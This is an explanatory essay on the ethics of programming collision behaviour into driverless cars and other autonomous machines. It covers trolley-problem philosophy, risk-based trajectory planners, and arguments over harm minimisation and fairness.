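# Programming Life-and-Death Choices into Autonomous Machines, and the Price of a Human Life

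## Trolley cases, autonomous machines and the two questions they raise

Autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars and delivery drones, steer themselves. Sometimes every movement available to such a machine may hurt somebody, and its engineers decide in advance what it will do then. The philosopher Jason Millar gave an example, which he called the tunnel problem, in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub. A driverless car with one passenger is travelling along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the car enters, a child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. If the car keeps going, the child will die. If it steers into the wall beside the entrance, the passenger will die instead.

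The case raises two questions. The first is whether engineers should write an explicit rule for such moments and, if so, which rule they could defend. In this report, a machine's collision rule is whatever determines its behaviour at that point, whether a written instruction or the result of training on data. The second question is about the price of a human life. A rule that chooses between the child and the passenger has to compare what happens to each, and the same software also weighs people's safety against lost time and damaged property. Critics object that writing down such comparisons puts a price on human life. Governments already use a figure that looks like a price, the value of a statistical life, to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

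### The trolley cases

Millar adapted the tunnel from the trolley cases, thought experiments in which an agent who knows the outcomes for certain must choose between two courses of action that each lead to someone's death. The British philosopher Philippa Foot started the modern discussion of them in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her example, a tram is out of control, and its driver can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. There are five workmen on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot compared this driver with a judge who faces a mob. The rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless someone is punished for a certain crime. The judge does not know who committed it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

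Both the driver and the judge can sacrifice one life to save five. Yet Foot expected her readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to be appalled if the judge made the same trade. She devised the two cases to test explanations of that difference.

Foot first examined the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of Catholic moral thought. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces Joseph Mangan's version, which has four conditions: the act is good or at least indifferent in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect does not produce the good one, and the reason for acting is grave enough to outweigh the harm. The driver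 meets these conditions. As Foot pointed out, if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not get off and kill him. The judge does not meet them, because his plan depends on his victim's death.

Foot came to think that this explanation was wrong. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients only by making a gas in a process that releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot instead distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them, and held that negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the hospital, however, would have to injure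 someone in order to help others.

Foot's answer relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who could help a drowning swimmer but stands by allows it. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, though consequentialists generally deny this. A person can also do harm by failing to act. Foot's example was an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up, rather than allowing someone else to spoil it.

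The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged Foot's answer in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In her case Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five people and on to one. Unlike the driver, the bystander kills nobody by doing nothing, so the choice is between killing one and letting five die. A surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs faces the same choice. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, neither the bystander nor the surgeon could act. Thomson thought that the surgeon must not operate, but that the bystander may throw the switch.

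Her footbridge case, which she called Fat Man, changes the method. The only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, and everyone Thomson had asked said this would be wrong. She had already considered a version of the switch case in which the side track loops back to the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one man's body. The bystander then needs the man there just as the pusher does, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. In her view, then, the fact that the pusher uses the man as a tool did not explain why pushing him is wrong. She proposed that a person may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means of redirecting it do not themselves violate anyone's rights. Throwing a switch violates no one's rights, but toppling a man off a bridge would violate his even if he landed unhurt.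 Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain this exemption.

Thomson later also gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts that in 2008 she added a third track, on which the bystander would die instead. Few people would choose it, and Thomson argued that someone unwilling to die to save the others may not make a stranger die for them. Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that the reasons for reducing the number of deaths remain. After half a century, philosophers still have not agreed on a principle that separates the permissible cases from the impermissible ones, or even on the verdict in the best-known case.

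These disputes draw on two broad families of moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the first, consequentialism, as the view that what is right depends only on consequences. Its most familiar form, act consequentialism, holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative would bring about a better balance of good over bad. Applied strictly, and with no further effects to consider, it requires the bystander to throw the switch, the pusher to push and the surgeon to operate.

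According to duty-based ethics, or deontology, results alone don't determine whether an act is right. On the best-known versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden however much good they would do, and a person may not kill an innocent even to prevent several other killings. Theories differ over exactly what is forbidden. Some focus on what the agent intends, which leads towards the doctrine of double effect, and others on what the agent causes, which leads towards the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

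It is unclear which of Foot's and Thomson's characters a driverless car resembles. A car that holds its course at the tunnel drives into the child, much as the tram driver who does nothing drives into the five, and in that respect it differs from a bystander. The bystander is also a stranger to everyone on the tracks, while the car carries a passenger who bought it or paid for the ride and has perhaps accepted some risk that a pedestrian has not. The encyclopedia's article on double effect raises these doubts and questions whether judgments about such bare cases are reliable enough to serve as precedents for programming vehicles.

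### How an autonomous machine chooses a path

A self-driving car on a real road does not have the certainty of the trolley cases. It detects objects with cameras and other sensors, and its software gives each object a confidence score and predicts where it will go. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a system that predicts a most likely path for each road user, with a spread of probabilities around it.

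The next component, the trajectory planner, generates possible paths and selects one of them, several times a second. In the design by Geisslinger and colleagues it does this in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's present position and speed, and estimates the risk that each path would bring to each road user.
2. It sorts the candidates by validity. A path that exceeds a set limit on risk stays in reserve, for use only if nothing better exists.
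3. It scores the best available group with a cost function, a formula that turns each path into a single number.
4. It executes the path with the lowest score, and a moment later begins again.

When acceptable paths exist, the score in this design combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When none exists, only risk counts. Other planners score paths differently. The one in *CorrRisk-WM* (2026) adds up scores for predicted intrusions and near misses, gives credit for progress along the route, adds a penalty for ending up to one side of the lane, and chooses the path with the lowest total.

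Engineers must also decide how a vehicle should respond when its software has uncertain information about another road user. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) compares planners that respond in opposite ways. One design drives more cautiously around that road user, while another gives less weight to the predicted collision and prioritizes staying in the middle of the lane. An engineer might reasonably choose either, but they would treat a partly visible cyclist differently.

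In this field, risk means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Geisslinger and colleagues measure severity on a scale from 0, a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the greatest possible harm. Suppose the car at the tunnel has two paths left, and its software produces the following estimates (the numbers are invented).

| Path | Possible event | Probability | Severity | Risk |
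|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Car hits child | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Brake and steer to the wall | Passenger hurt against wall | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Brake and steer to the wall | Car still hits child | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

Braking in the lane carries a total risk of 0.24, and steering to the wall 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. A planner that minimises total risk therefore steers to the wall, but by a thin margin. If the software had estimated the chance of hitting the child at 0.25, braking would score 0.20 and the planner would brake instead. It would also brake if the engineers had counted harm to the passenger at 1.2 times harm to anyone else, because steering to the wall would then score about 0.26. Either change would alter who gets hurt, even if nobody had written an instruction about children and walls.

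A planner that accepted no risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Some risk therefore always remains, and the planner's settings help decide who bears it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that could consider either the risk to its own car alone or the risk to everyone. When it considered the risk to everyone, the car took on roughly 7 to 9 per cent more risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by between 8 and 22 per cent. The scenarios were ordinary merges and turns, unlike the tunnel case, and the other vehicles did not react to the car, so the exact figures may not carry over to real traffic. The researchers note that deciding how to balance such interests currently falls mainly to the designer.

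### Why a programmer's choice differs from a driver's

A human driver who meets the child at the tunnel has perhaps a second to act. The driver's response is closer to a reflex than a decision, and most people would hesitate to blame anyone for either outcome. The programmer makes the choice months or years earlier, with time to run simulations, take advice, and change the rule if it looks wrong. The programmer therefore can't use panic or surprise as an excuse.

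The programmer also chooses for every car that runs the software. A setting that makes cars pass slightly closer to cyclists might raise the chance of a collision by one in ten million per pass. No single driver could notice the difference, but a fleet that passes cyclists a billion times a year would hit about a hundred more of them each year. The programmer can foresee that number but not who those cyclists will be, whereas Foot's driver can see the man he is about to kill.

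This reach was part of what worried Millar about the tunnel case. In the Robohub article, he argued that a designer who picks the outcome treats the problem as though it had one right answer for all similar situations. He compared the passenger to a patient deciding whether to accept chemotherapy, a choice that doctors do not make for the patient.

There is also a philosophical difference, because the programmer is choosing a policy, and a policy has effects that a single act may lack. One secret killing by Thomson's surgeon might save four lives on balance, but a known rule permitting such killings would frighten people away from hospitals. For this sort of reason, some consequentialists assess general rules first and then judge acts by whether they follow those rules. A collision rule may likewise change how people behave around the machine, including whether they will buy it.

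The same questions arise for machines that never use a road. If a drone loses power over a town, its software may have to choose between landing in a car park with people in it and landing in a river that will destroy the aircraft. A driverless train cannot swerve, and the emergency braking that might save a person on the line can throw standing passengers to the floor. A factory robot that halts the moment a worker steps too close may ruin the part it is holding. Some table saws sense contact with skin and stop the blade within milliseconds, which usually ruins the blade and the brake. The maker has to make the trigger sensitive enough to prevent the loss of a finger, but not so sensitive that damp wood sets it off and wrecks the equipment for nothing.

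## Whether a rule for unavoidable harm is needed at all

Much of the car industry regards the tunnel problem as a distraction. In its view a careful driverless car brakes when something goes wrong and never picks a victim, so nobody needs to write a rule for picking one. People who want explicit rules rely on an argument with four steps. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, gave a version of it that draws on the engineer Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin:

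1. Some collisions will be unavoidable, however well the machine drives.
2. The machine will do something in those collisions.
3. What it does follows from its design.
4. Its designers should therefore choose that behaviour deliberately.

The first three steps are factual, while the fourth is a moral conclusion that Nyholm and Smids defend by appealing to responsibility. They argue that engineers who know such collisions will happen but don't plan the car's response knowingly give up control over it.

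In their example, a heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. If the car stays where it is, the impact will kill all five. If it swerves on to the pavement, it will kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers have no time to take the wheel.

### Whether some collisions are unavoidable

A car is heavy and moves fast, so it needs distance to stop. Better sensors detect hazards sooner, but they cannot help much when a pedestrian or another driver changes direction within that distance. Handing control back to a passenger often doesn't help either, because people are slow to switch their attention to the road.

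David Twohig, who used to work for the American robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). On this view, a driverless car could, in theory, always prevent an accident. The French motoring site follows the claim with a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, made the more modest claim that a choice between victims would usually mean the engineers had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016).

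A collision in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child, counts against Twohig's argument. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) lists it among the failures of driverless cars. By Waymo's account, the child ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who suffered minor injuries. That account doesn't suggest that the car had anywhere safer to go. The American road-safety regulator then opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

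The regulator's question is close to Chatham's point, since whether a car can avoid a collision depends on how fast it was already going. A car that slowed to walking pace beside every parked vehicle could stop for almost any child who stepped out, but hardly anyone would ride in it. At any speed passengers would accept, someone can step out too close for the car to stop.

Waymo seems to accept this. According to Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), the company has said that it has a plan for when one of its cars kills someone. The article objects that people should be planning for a world in which no car kills anyone. Safer streets would make unavoidable collisions rarer, but for now the cars have to drive on existing streets.

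### What "just brake" leaves open

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that unavoidable collisions often involve a choice between victims. In a trolley case, the car cannot avoid a crash but can still control who gets hurt. If its systems have failed, it has no such control. If they are working and a pedestrian steps out, the outcome depends on speed. At low speed the car has time to choose, but the harms are unequal, since the pedestrian might die while a passenger whose car hits a wall might only be injured. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little room left to steer. Himmelreich presents this cautiously, as a tension whose strength depends on engineering facts.

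The tension is weaker where the danger comes from another vehicle. In the truck example, much of the crash energy comes from the truck, so the car could be going slowly enough to steer. The low-speed case also still involves a real choice between probable injury to one person and possible death for another, though it is less clear-cut than the cases philosophers prefer.

Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that accounting for vehicle dynamics removes the dilemma. On her account, a car in any of these situations should make the best emergency stop it can. One reason is that braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, so a car that swerves brakes less hard and hits whatever it hits at a higher speed.

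This simplified calculation of the size of the effect uses invented figures and ignores the delay before a car responds to its steering. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has enough grip to slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs about 12 metres to stop. A child falls into the road 10 metres ahead.

- **Braking in a straight line:** the car hits the child at about 21 kilometres an hour.
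- **Braking and swerving:** if the car uses 60 per cent of its grip to steer, it keeps 80 per cent for braking, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). After 10 metres it is still doing about 29 kilometres an hour, with roughly twice the energy, but it has moved about two metres sideways. It misses the child and hits whatever is there instead.

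If the car would hit a second child by swerving, Davnall is plainly right that it should brake in its lane. If it would hit a wall instead, the choice is between crashing at 29 kilometres an hour with a belted passenger and striking a child at 21. Engineers can calculate those speeds from mechanics, but someone still has to compare the injuries.

Chatham gave two more practical reasons for braking. The car has more certain information about what is directly in front of it, and it controls its movement more precisely when it brakes. Together with the physics, these reasons make braking a very good default, but it is still a rule for collisions. A car that always brakes in its lane leaves the remaining risk with whoever is ahead of it. A company that ships such a car has therefore decided, perhaps rightly, that in the tunnel case the car will hit the child rather than swerve.

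Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* makes a similar point about responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance from other road users. The rules do not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but a car following them would still do something when one occurred. So the second step of the argument, that nothing a moving car can do counts as taking no action, holds.

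The third step is harder to defend for a machine that learns. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects self-driving cars to rely on a kind of mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. A car running such a model never knows the exact state of the world. It keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states, and updates it with every new observation. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

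r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward the car receives at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In this process, the car takes one small action, which shifts the probabilities a little, and a fraction of a second later it takes another. No point in the sequence corresponds to the moment when Thomson's bystander decides whether to throw the switch. Engineers also could not simply insert the correct answer to a dilemma. As Roff writes, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." They would have to train the car on hundreds or thousands of staged cases, and someone would first have to decide which outcome was correct in each.

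Designers of such a car choose its rewards, though Roff shows that they do not pick victims one case at a time. If the penalty for injuring a pedestrian is twice the penalty for injuring a passenger, that ratio affects every small action on the way to a crash. Roff accepts this and thinks people should question the engineers who choose a system's objectives. But designers cannot be certain of the result, even with testing, because a trained car may do something unforeseen in a situation unlike any it has met. The third step therefore holds in a weaker form, that the design strongly influences what the car does but does not determine it in every case.

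### How often a car would choose between victims

The industry's other main argument is that such choices hardly ever arise. Iagnemma makes it in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, writing as the head of a driverless-car company. In a real trolley case, a driver must notice the coming crash in time to consider alternatives, must have only one other path, which also leads to a fatal collision, and must still be able to steer into it. Iagnemma observes that crashes of this kind never appear in the news or in court judgments. Automation should make them rarer still, because a car that can sense in every direction and react quickly can usually find another path or slow down more.

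The best-known early crashes fit this account. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) lists several. In 2016 a Google car collided with a bus, and Google promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do. Later that year a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the man inside the Tesla. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. In each case the car failed to perceive or predict something, and none of the cars is known to have weighed one person against another.

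Robotaxis have since driven much further. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, gives Waymo's figures for more than 220 million miles. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, its cars were involved in 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and injuries to pedestrians were down by 93 per cent. These figures are strong evidence that the cars prevent harm, but they provide no evidence about choices between victims, because crash counts do not record which other paths were open to the car.

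Even if no choice between victims arose in those 220 million miles, that would reveal little about how rare such choices are. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it would show with 95 per cent confidence only that they arise no more than about once per 73 million miles. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, based on the 2024 death toll and death rate that Defant cites. If driverless cars did all of that driving, the number of such choices could be anywhere from none to about 45,000 a year.

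Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites a similar calculation by Samuel Schwartz. On some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so one trolley case in every 12 billion miles would still produce about 1,000 a year. Schwartz only supposes this rate, but he is right that something very rare per mile can be fairly common per year. For this reason, Himmelreich refuses to argue from the rarity of trolley cases, despite his doubts about them. They will happen eventually, and programmers have to prepare the car for them even if they are rare.

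The rarity of these dilemmas affects how much effort the question deserves. Iagnemma fears that public attention to imaginary dilemmas could slow the arrival of cars that are reliably safer than human drivers. Almost 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so a long delay to agree on the perfect collision rule could easily lead to more deaths than the rule would ever prevent. This is a good argument against holding cars back until philosophers agree, but it doesn't justify a company leaving its own collision rule unexamined, since the company can review the rule while the cars are running.

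### What designers can learn from trolley cases

Nyholm and Smids accept all four steps of the argument but still think that trolley cases are a poor guide to the choice, because the two differ in three ways.

One difference is that Thomson's bystander decides alone and on the spot, knowing only a handful of facts, while car makers, engineers, lawyers and citizens decide together and in advance how a car will behave, and can consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids add that this may change which principle is appropriate. Minimising the expected number of deaths can seem more reasonable as an advance plan than as a standard for judging what a frightened driver did.

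Trolley cases also differ from real crashes in how they treat responsibility. A teacher who presents a trolley case usually tells students to ignore the law and whose fault the situation is. After a real crash, those are among the first things people ask about. Nyholm and Smids distinguish responsibility for past events from responsibility for shaping future ones, and think a car's designers must deal with both. The people on the trolley tracks are also usually equally innocent. Nyholm later noted a point made by the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that if one person's recklessness created the danger, it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

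The remaining difference is certainty. In the truck example, the car can only estimate the truck's weight and speed. The truck driver might brake or steer back into lane. The road might be slippery, the passengers might not be wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian might jump clear. Many people would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain in order to save the five passengers, but might accept exposing him to a 1 per cent chance of death.

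Not every difference between two cases matters. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* sensibly asks critics to explain why a difference stops people from applying a judgement about one case to the other. Uncertainty is the difference that most clearly meets this test. A verdict about certain death does not reveal at what probability, somewhere between 1 and 100 per cent, a person would change their mind, and a trajectory planner needs that information.

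The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues would go further and stop using dilemmas to guide engineering. They propose testing driverless cars for common sense in realistic traffic, much as an examiner tests a learner driver. Such tests would probably prevent far more injuries than refining a collision rule would. But a car that passed them all could still be unable to stop in time to avoid hitting a child.

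Geoff Keeling, by contrast, defends trolley cases as idealisations. As Nyholm reports the argument, Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which is useful in theory even though it does not describe how every real gas behaves. By removing everything except the child and the passenger, the tunnel case helps people find out what their priorities are, even if nobody expects it to happen. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law and correct for it, while moral philosophers have no agreed way to convert a judgement about certain death into one about a small risk.

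Goodall shares many of the doubts about trolley cases but finds a more modest use for them, as edge cases that expose bad rules. Suppose a company programs its cars to maximise everyone's safety, and one of them has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Under this rule, the car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to penalise a rider for being careful. The designers would then know that they need to limit the rule or make the car ignore helmets.

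A strict ranking can fail in a different way. A car might be required to avoid hitting other vehicles whenever it has any chance of doing so. If a crash were likely, the car might then accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of getting clear, even though braking would lead to only a mild bump. How often either case occurs doesn't matter for testing a rule, just as software testers try inputs that few users will ever type.

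Nyholm now holds a milder view than the one he took with Smids. He recommends trolley cases as one method among several, and thinks that even listing how they differ from real crashes has helped show what matters in real crashes.

### Ethical choice in ordinary driving

Goodall mainly proposed shifting the focus from dilemmas to risk management, which compares actions by the risk each would bring. Investigators can trace the calculation after a crash, and engineers can adjust the numbers. Risk management also always produces a choice of action, while a list of prohibitions may rule out everything the car could do. Its main advantage is that it covers the long stretches of driving when no crash is imminent.

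A 2015 Google patent describes a car stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic lights. The car could move into the left lane to see whether the lights are red or the truck has broken down. This would slightly raise the chance of a crash, because the sensors might miss a vehicle in the car's blind spot. The software therefore has to weigh better information against that risk, even though no one is in immediate danger.

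Lane position makes the conflict between people clearer. A 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson, two leaders of Google's self-driving project, describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car keeps a little closer to the small car, presumably because a collision with the truck would be worse. This may well reduce the total harm, but it also moves some risk from the truck driver to the people in the small car, who have not agreed to it and get nothing in return.

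Following distance works the same way. Heavy vehicles tend to do more damage in a crash, so an engineer might reasonably have the car leave more space behind them. It would then follow small, cheap cars more closely and hit them more often. If poorer people own most of those cars, a setting meant purely for safety would put more of the danger on them.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) argues that driverless cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone programs them to, and that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" do not determine how they distribute it. A car on a motorway has to take some position in its lane, and a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic has to treat some gap as large enough. In an essay on robotaxis and congestion, O'Malley (2026) describes a collision in London on 27 June 2026 between a motorbike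 and a Waymo taxi attempting such a turn. If engineers require a longer gap, they protect oncoming riders but make the passengers and the traffic behind wait longer.

How much space to leave a cyclist is perhaps the most familiar example. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about such a case. An automated car is carrying a passenger who has to reach an important meeting on time. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road where solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane. That lane is empty for the moment, but no safe place to pass is in sight.

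The car can stay behind the cyclist and make the passenger late, squeeze past within the lane and endanger the cyclist, or cross the lines, which breaks the law and risks meeting an oncoming vehicle. The specialists consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. The framework that Suryana and colleagues drew from the interviews lets a car break a traffic rule when obeying it strictly would undermine something more important. The specialists also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance.

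Choices like these affect everyone who uses a street, so Himmelreich does not want manufacturers to make them alone. In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, he argues that a city or a society has to agree on them, balancing the interests of the people at a single crossing with what is good for the traffic system as a whole.

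## Minimising harm and the rules that compete with it

The most obvious collision rule is that a car that cannot avoid hurting people should hurt them as little as possible. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asks whether cars should do this, always put their owners first, or follow some other principle. Philosophers have proposed several others, each of which leads to a different choice in at least some crashes.

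### What the rule counts

Under the harm-minimisation rule, a car takes the action with the least expected total injury and death. For each possible action *a*, the planner adds up the risks to everyone, as in the tunnel example:

H(a) = Σ p × s

Here p is the probability of each harm to each person, and s is its severity.

The rule minimises expected harm, so a 10 per cent chance of death for each of ten people counts the same as one certain death, although many people would feel differently about the two.

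The formula also does not define severity. Suppose a car can steer left, with a 4 per cent chance of killing a 75-year-old man, or right, with a 3 per cent chance of killing a 25-year-old woman and a 50 per cent chance of seriously injuring her. The man can expect to live another 12 years and the woman another 57 (all the numbers are invented).

| What the planner counts | Left | Right | Choice |
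|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0.04 | 0.03 | Right |
| Deaths, and serious injuries at a tenth of a death | 0.04 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | Left |
| Years of life lost | 0.04 × 12 = 0.48 | 0.03 × 57 = 1.71 | Left |

An engineer cannot program "minimise harm" until somebody chooses how to measure harm, and that choice can determine who gets hit.

A further difficulty with adding up harms is that enough small losses can outweigh a grave one. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or cause a rock slide that will destroy a thousand people's parked cars. He thinks the driver should cause the rock slide, and so prefers a version of the rule that counts a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the harms on the other side. He does not say exactly how serious it must be,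 so an engineer would still have to set the threshold. The calculations below avoid this problem by counting only deaths.

### The argument from prior consent

The best argument for minimising harm is that everyone could have agreed to it in advance. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) discusses a version of this argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, so a self-interested person should want the rule that gives them the best chance of survival across all the positions they might be in.

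An example from Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) shows how this works. Four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car, in front of a driverless car with one passenger. If the car brakes in its lane, the passenger has a 0.99 chance of survival and each pedestrian has 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has 0.01 and each pedestrian 0.99. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have these chances of survival:

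- Braking: (0.99 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ 5 = 0.238
- Swerving: (0.01 + 4 × 0.99) ÷ 5 = 0.794

Swerving is also the right choice under the harm-minimisation rule, because it leads to 1.03 expected deaths and braking leads to 3.81. The two calculations must agree, because the expected number of deaths is five minus the sum of the survival chances. The economist John Harsanyi used the same reasoning in 1953 to argue that a self-interested person with an equal chance of every position in society would choose the highest average welfare. The argument is attractive because people don't have to be utilitarians to have a reason to accept the rule beforehand, and this includes the passenger who dies.

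However, people do not have an equal chance of being in each position. One person rides in a robotaxi twice a day and hardly ever walks, while another walks everywhere and cannot afford the fare. With the survival chances above, swerving is better for a person only if they expect to be the passenger in less than about 49 per cent of the crashes like this that involve them. The regular rider may well expect a higher share, and would then be safer if cars braked. A rule that counts years of life has a similar problem, since an 80-year-old already knows that it puts them at a disadvantage.

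A defender can reply that people ought to choose as if they didn't know their own position, because a fair rule should not depend on who rides and who walks. Hübner and White point out that Harsanyi used the equal chances as a moral condition, while Gogoll and Müller treat them as a fact about what people can know. The moral version is much stronger, but it no longer shows that the rule serves everybody's own interest, since regular riders would have to accept a worse chance for the sake of fairness.

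Hübner and White also object that the same reasoning would justify the survival lottery, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Everyone receives a number. Whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it and give the organs to the patients. Each person's chance of survival goes up, yet most people find the scheme unacceptable. A defender of the collision rule can reply that road users already share the dangers and benefits of traffic, whereas a healthy person at home has no part in other people's organ failure. This reply is persuasive when the person at risk is a driver or passenger, but less so when it is someone sitting in a roadside café.

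### Hard cases for the rule

Goodall's helmet case tests whether minimising harm penalises careful people. If a collision would kill a motorcyclist without a helmet 50 per cent of the time and one with a helmet 30 per cent of the time, a car that must hit one of them would minimise harm by hitting the one with the helmet. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) quotes a magazine article by Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist, who wrote that he might not wear his helmet if he knew that cars worked this way.

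Leben calls the worry about incentives silly, and the numbers support him. A helmet lowers this rider's chance of death by 20 percentage points in an ordinary crash, but raises it from zero to 30 per cent in a helmet dilemma. Riding without one would therefore be safer only if such dilemmas made up more than 40 per cent of the rider's crashes.

The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Leben replies that the car is not punishing the careful rider, because punishment depends on intention and the program is designed only to maximise the chance of survival. This is true, but the careful rider still bears all the danger because she was careful, and the company knew in advance that she would. A better reply is to limit the rule so that the planner cannot use information about helmets. If the car chose between the riders at random, each collision would cause an average of 0.4 deaths rather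 than 0.3. Since such collisions are very rare, one extra death in every ten of them seems acceptable if it avoids penalising people who protect themselves.

In Kauppinen's case Reckless, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The truck cannot brake in time and can miss them only by steering on to the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Minimising harm would mean steering at Sven, since one death is better than three. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the three runners created the danger.

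The formula for H includes probabilities and severities but not responsibility. A defender of the formula might answer that if cars swerved on to footpaths to spare groups in the road, people would run into the road more freely, and a planner that looked far enough ahead would count the resulting deaths. That could favour braking, but only if braking led to less expected harm overall. Sven's complaint doesn't seem to depend on how other pedestrians would react.

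The harm-minimising rule would sacrifice one passenger to save four pedestrians. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, observes that few consumers would buy a car that they expected to do this, even if they wanted everyone else to have one. The rule could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. If driverless cars would save 10,000 lives a year, a rule that put buyers off and delayed the cars by a month would lead to more than 800 deaths, and it would have to save at least as many lives in dilemmas to make up for them. The rule also requires cars to count people correctly, which current systems cannot always do, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*.

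This case also raises the objection that the rule treats people as interchangeable, which is similar to the American political philosopher John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism in general. The pedestrians' survival does not compensate the passenger, who is a separate person with only one life. Defenders reply that counting each person once is a form of equal respect, and that braking would give the passenger's life more weight than any pedestrian's. Their reply is strong here because each of the four stands to lose as much as the passenger. It would be weaker if the rule let many minor injuries outweigh one death, but Kauppinen's threshold would prevent that.

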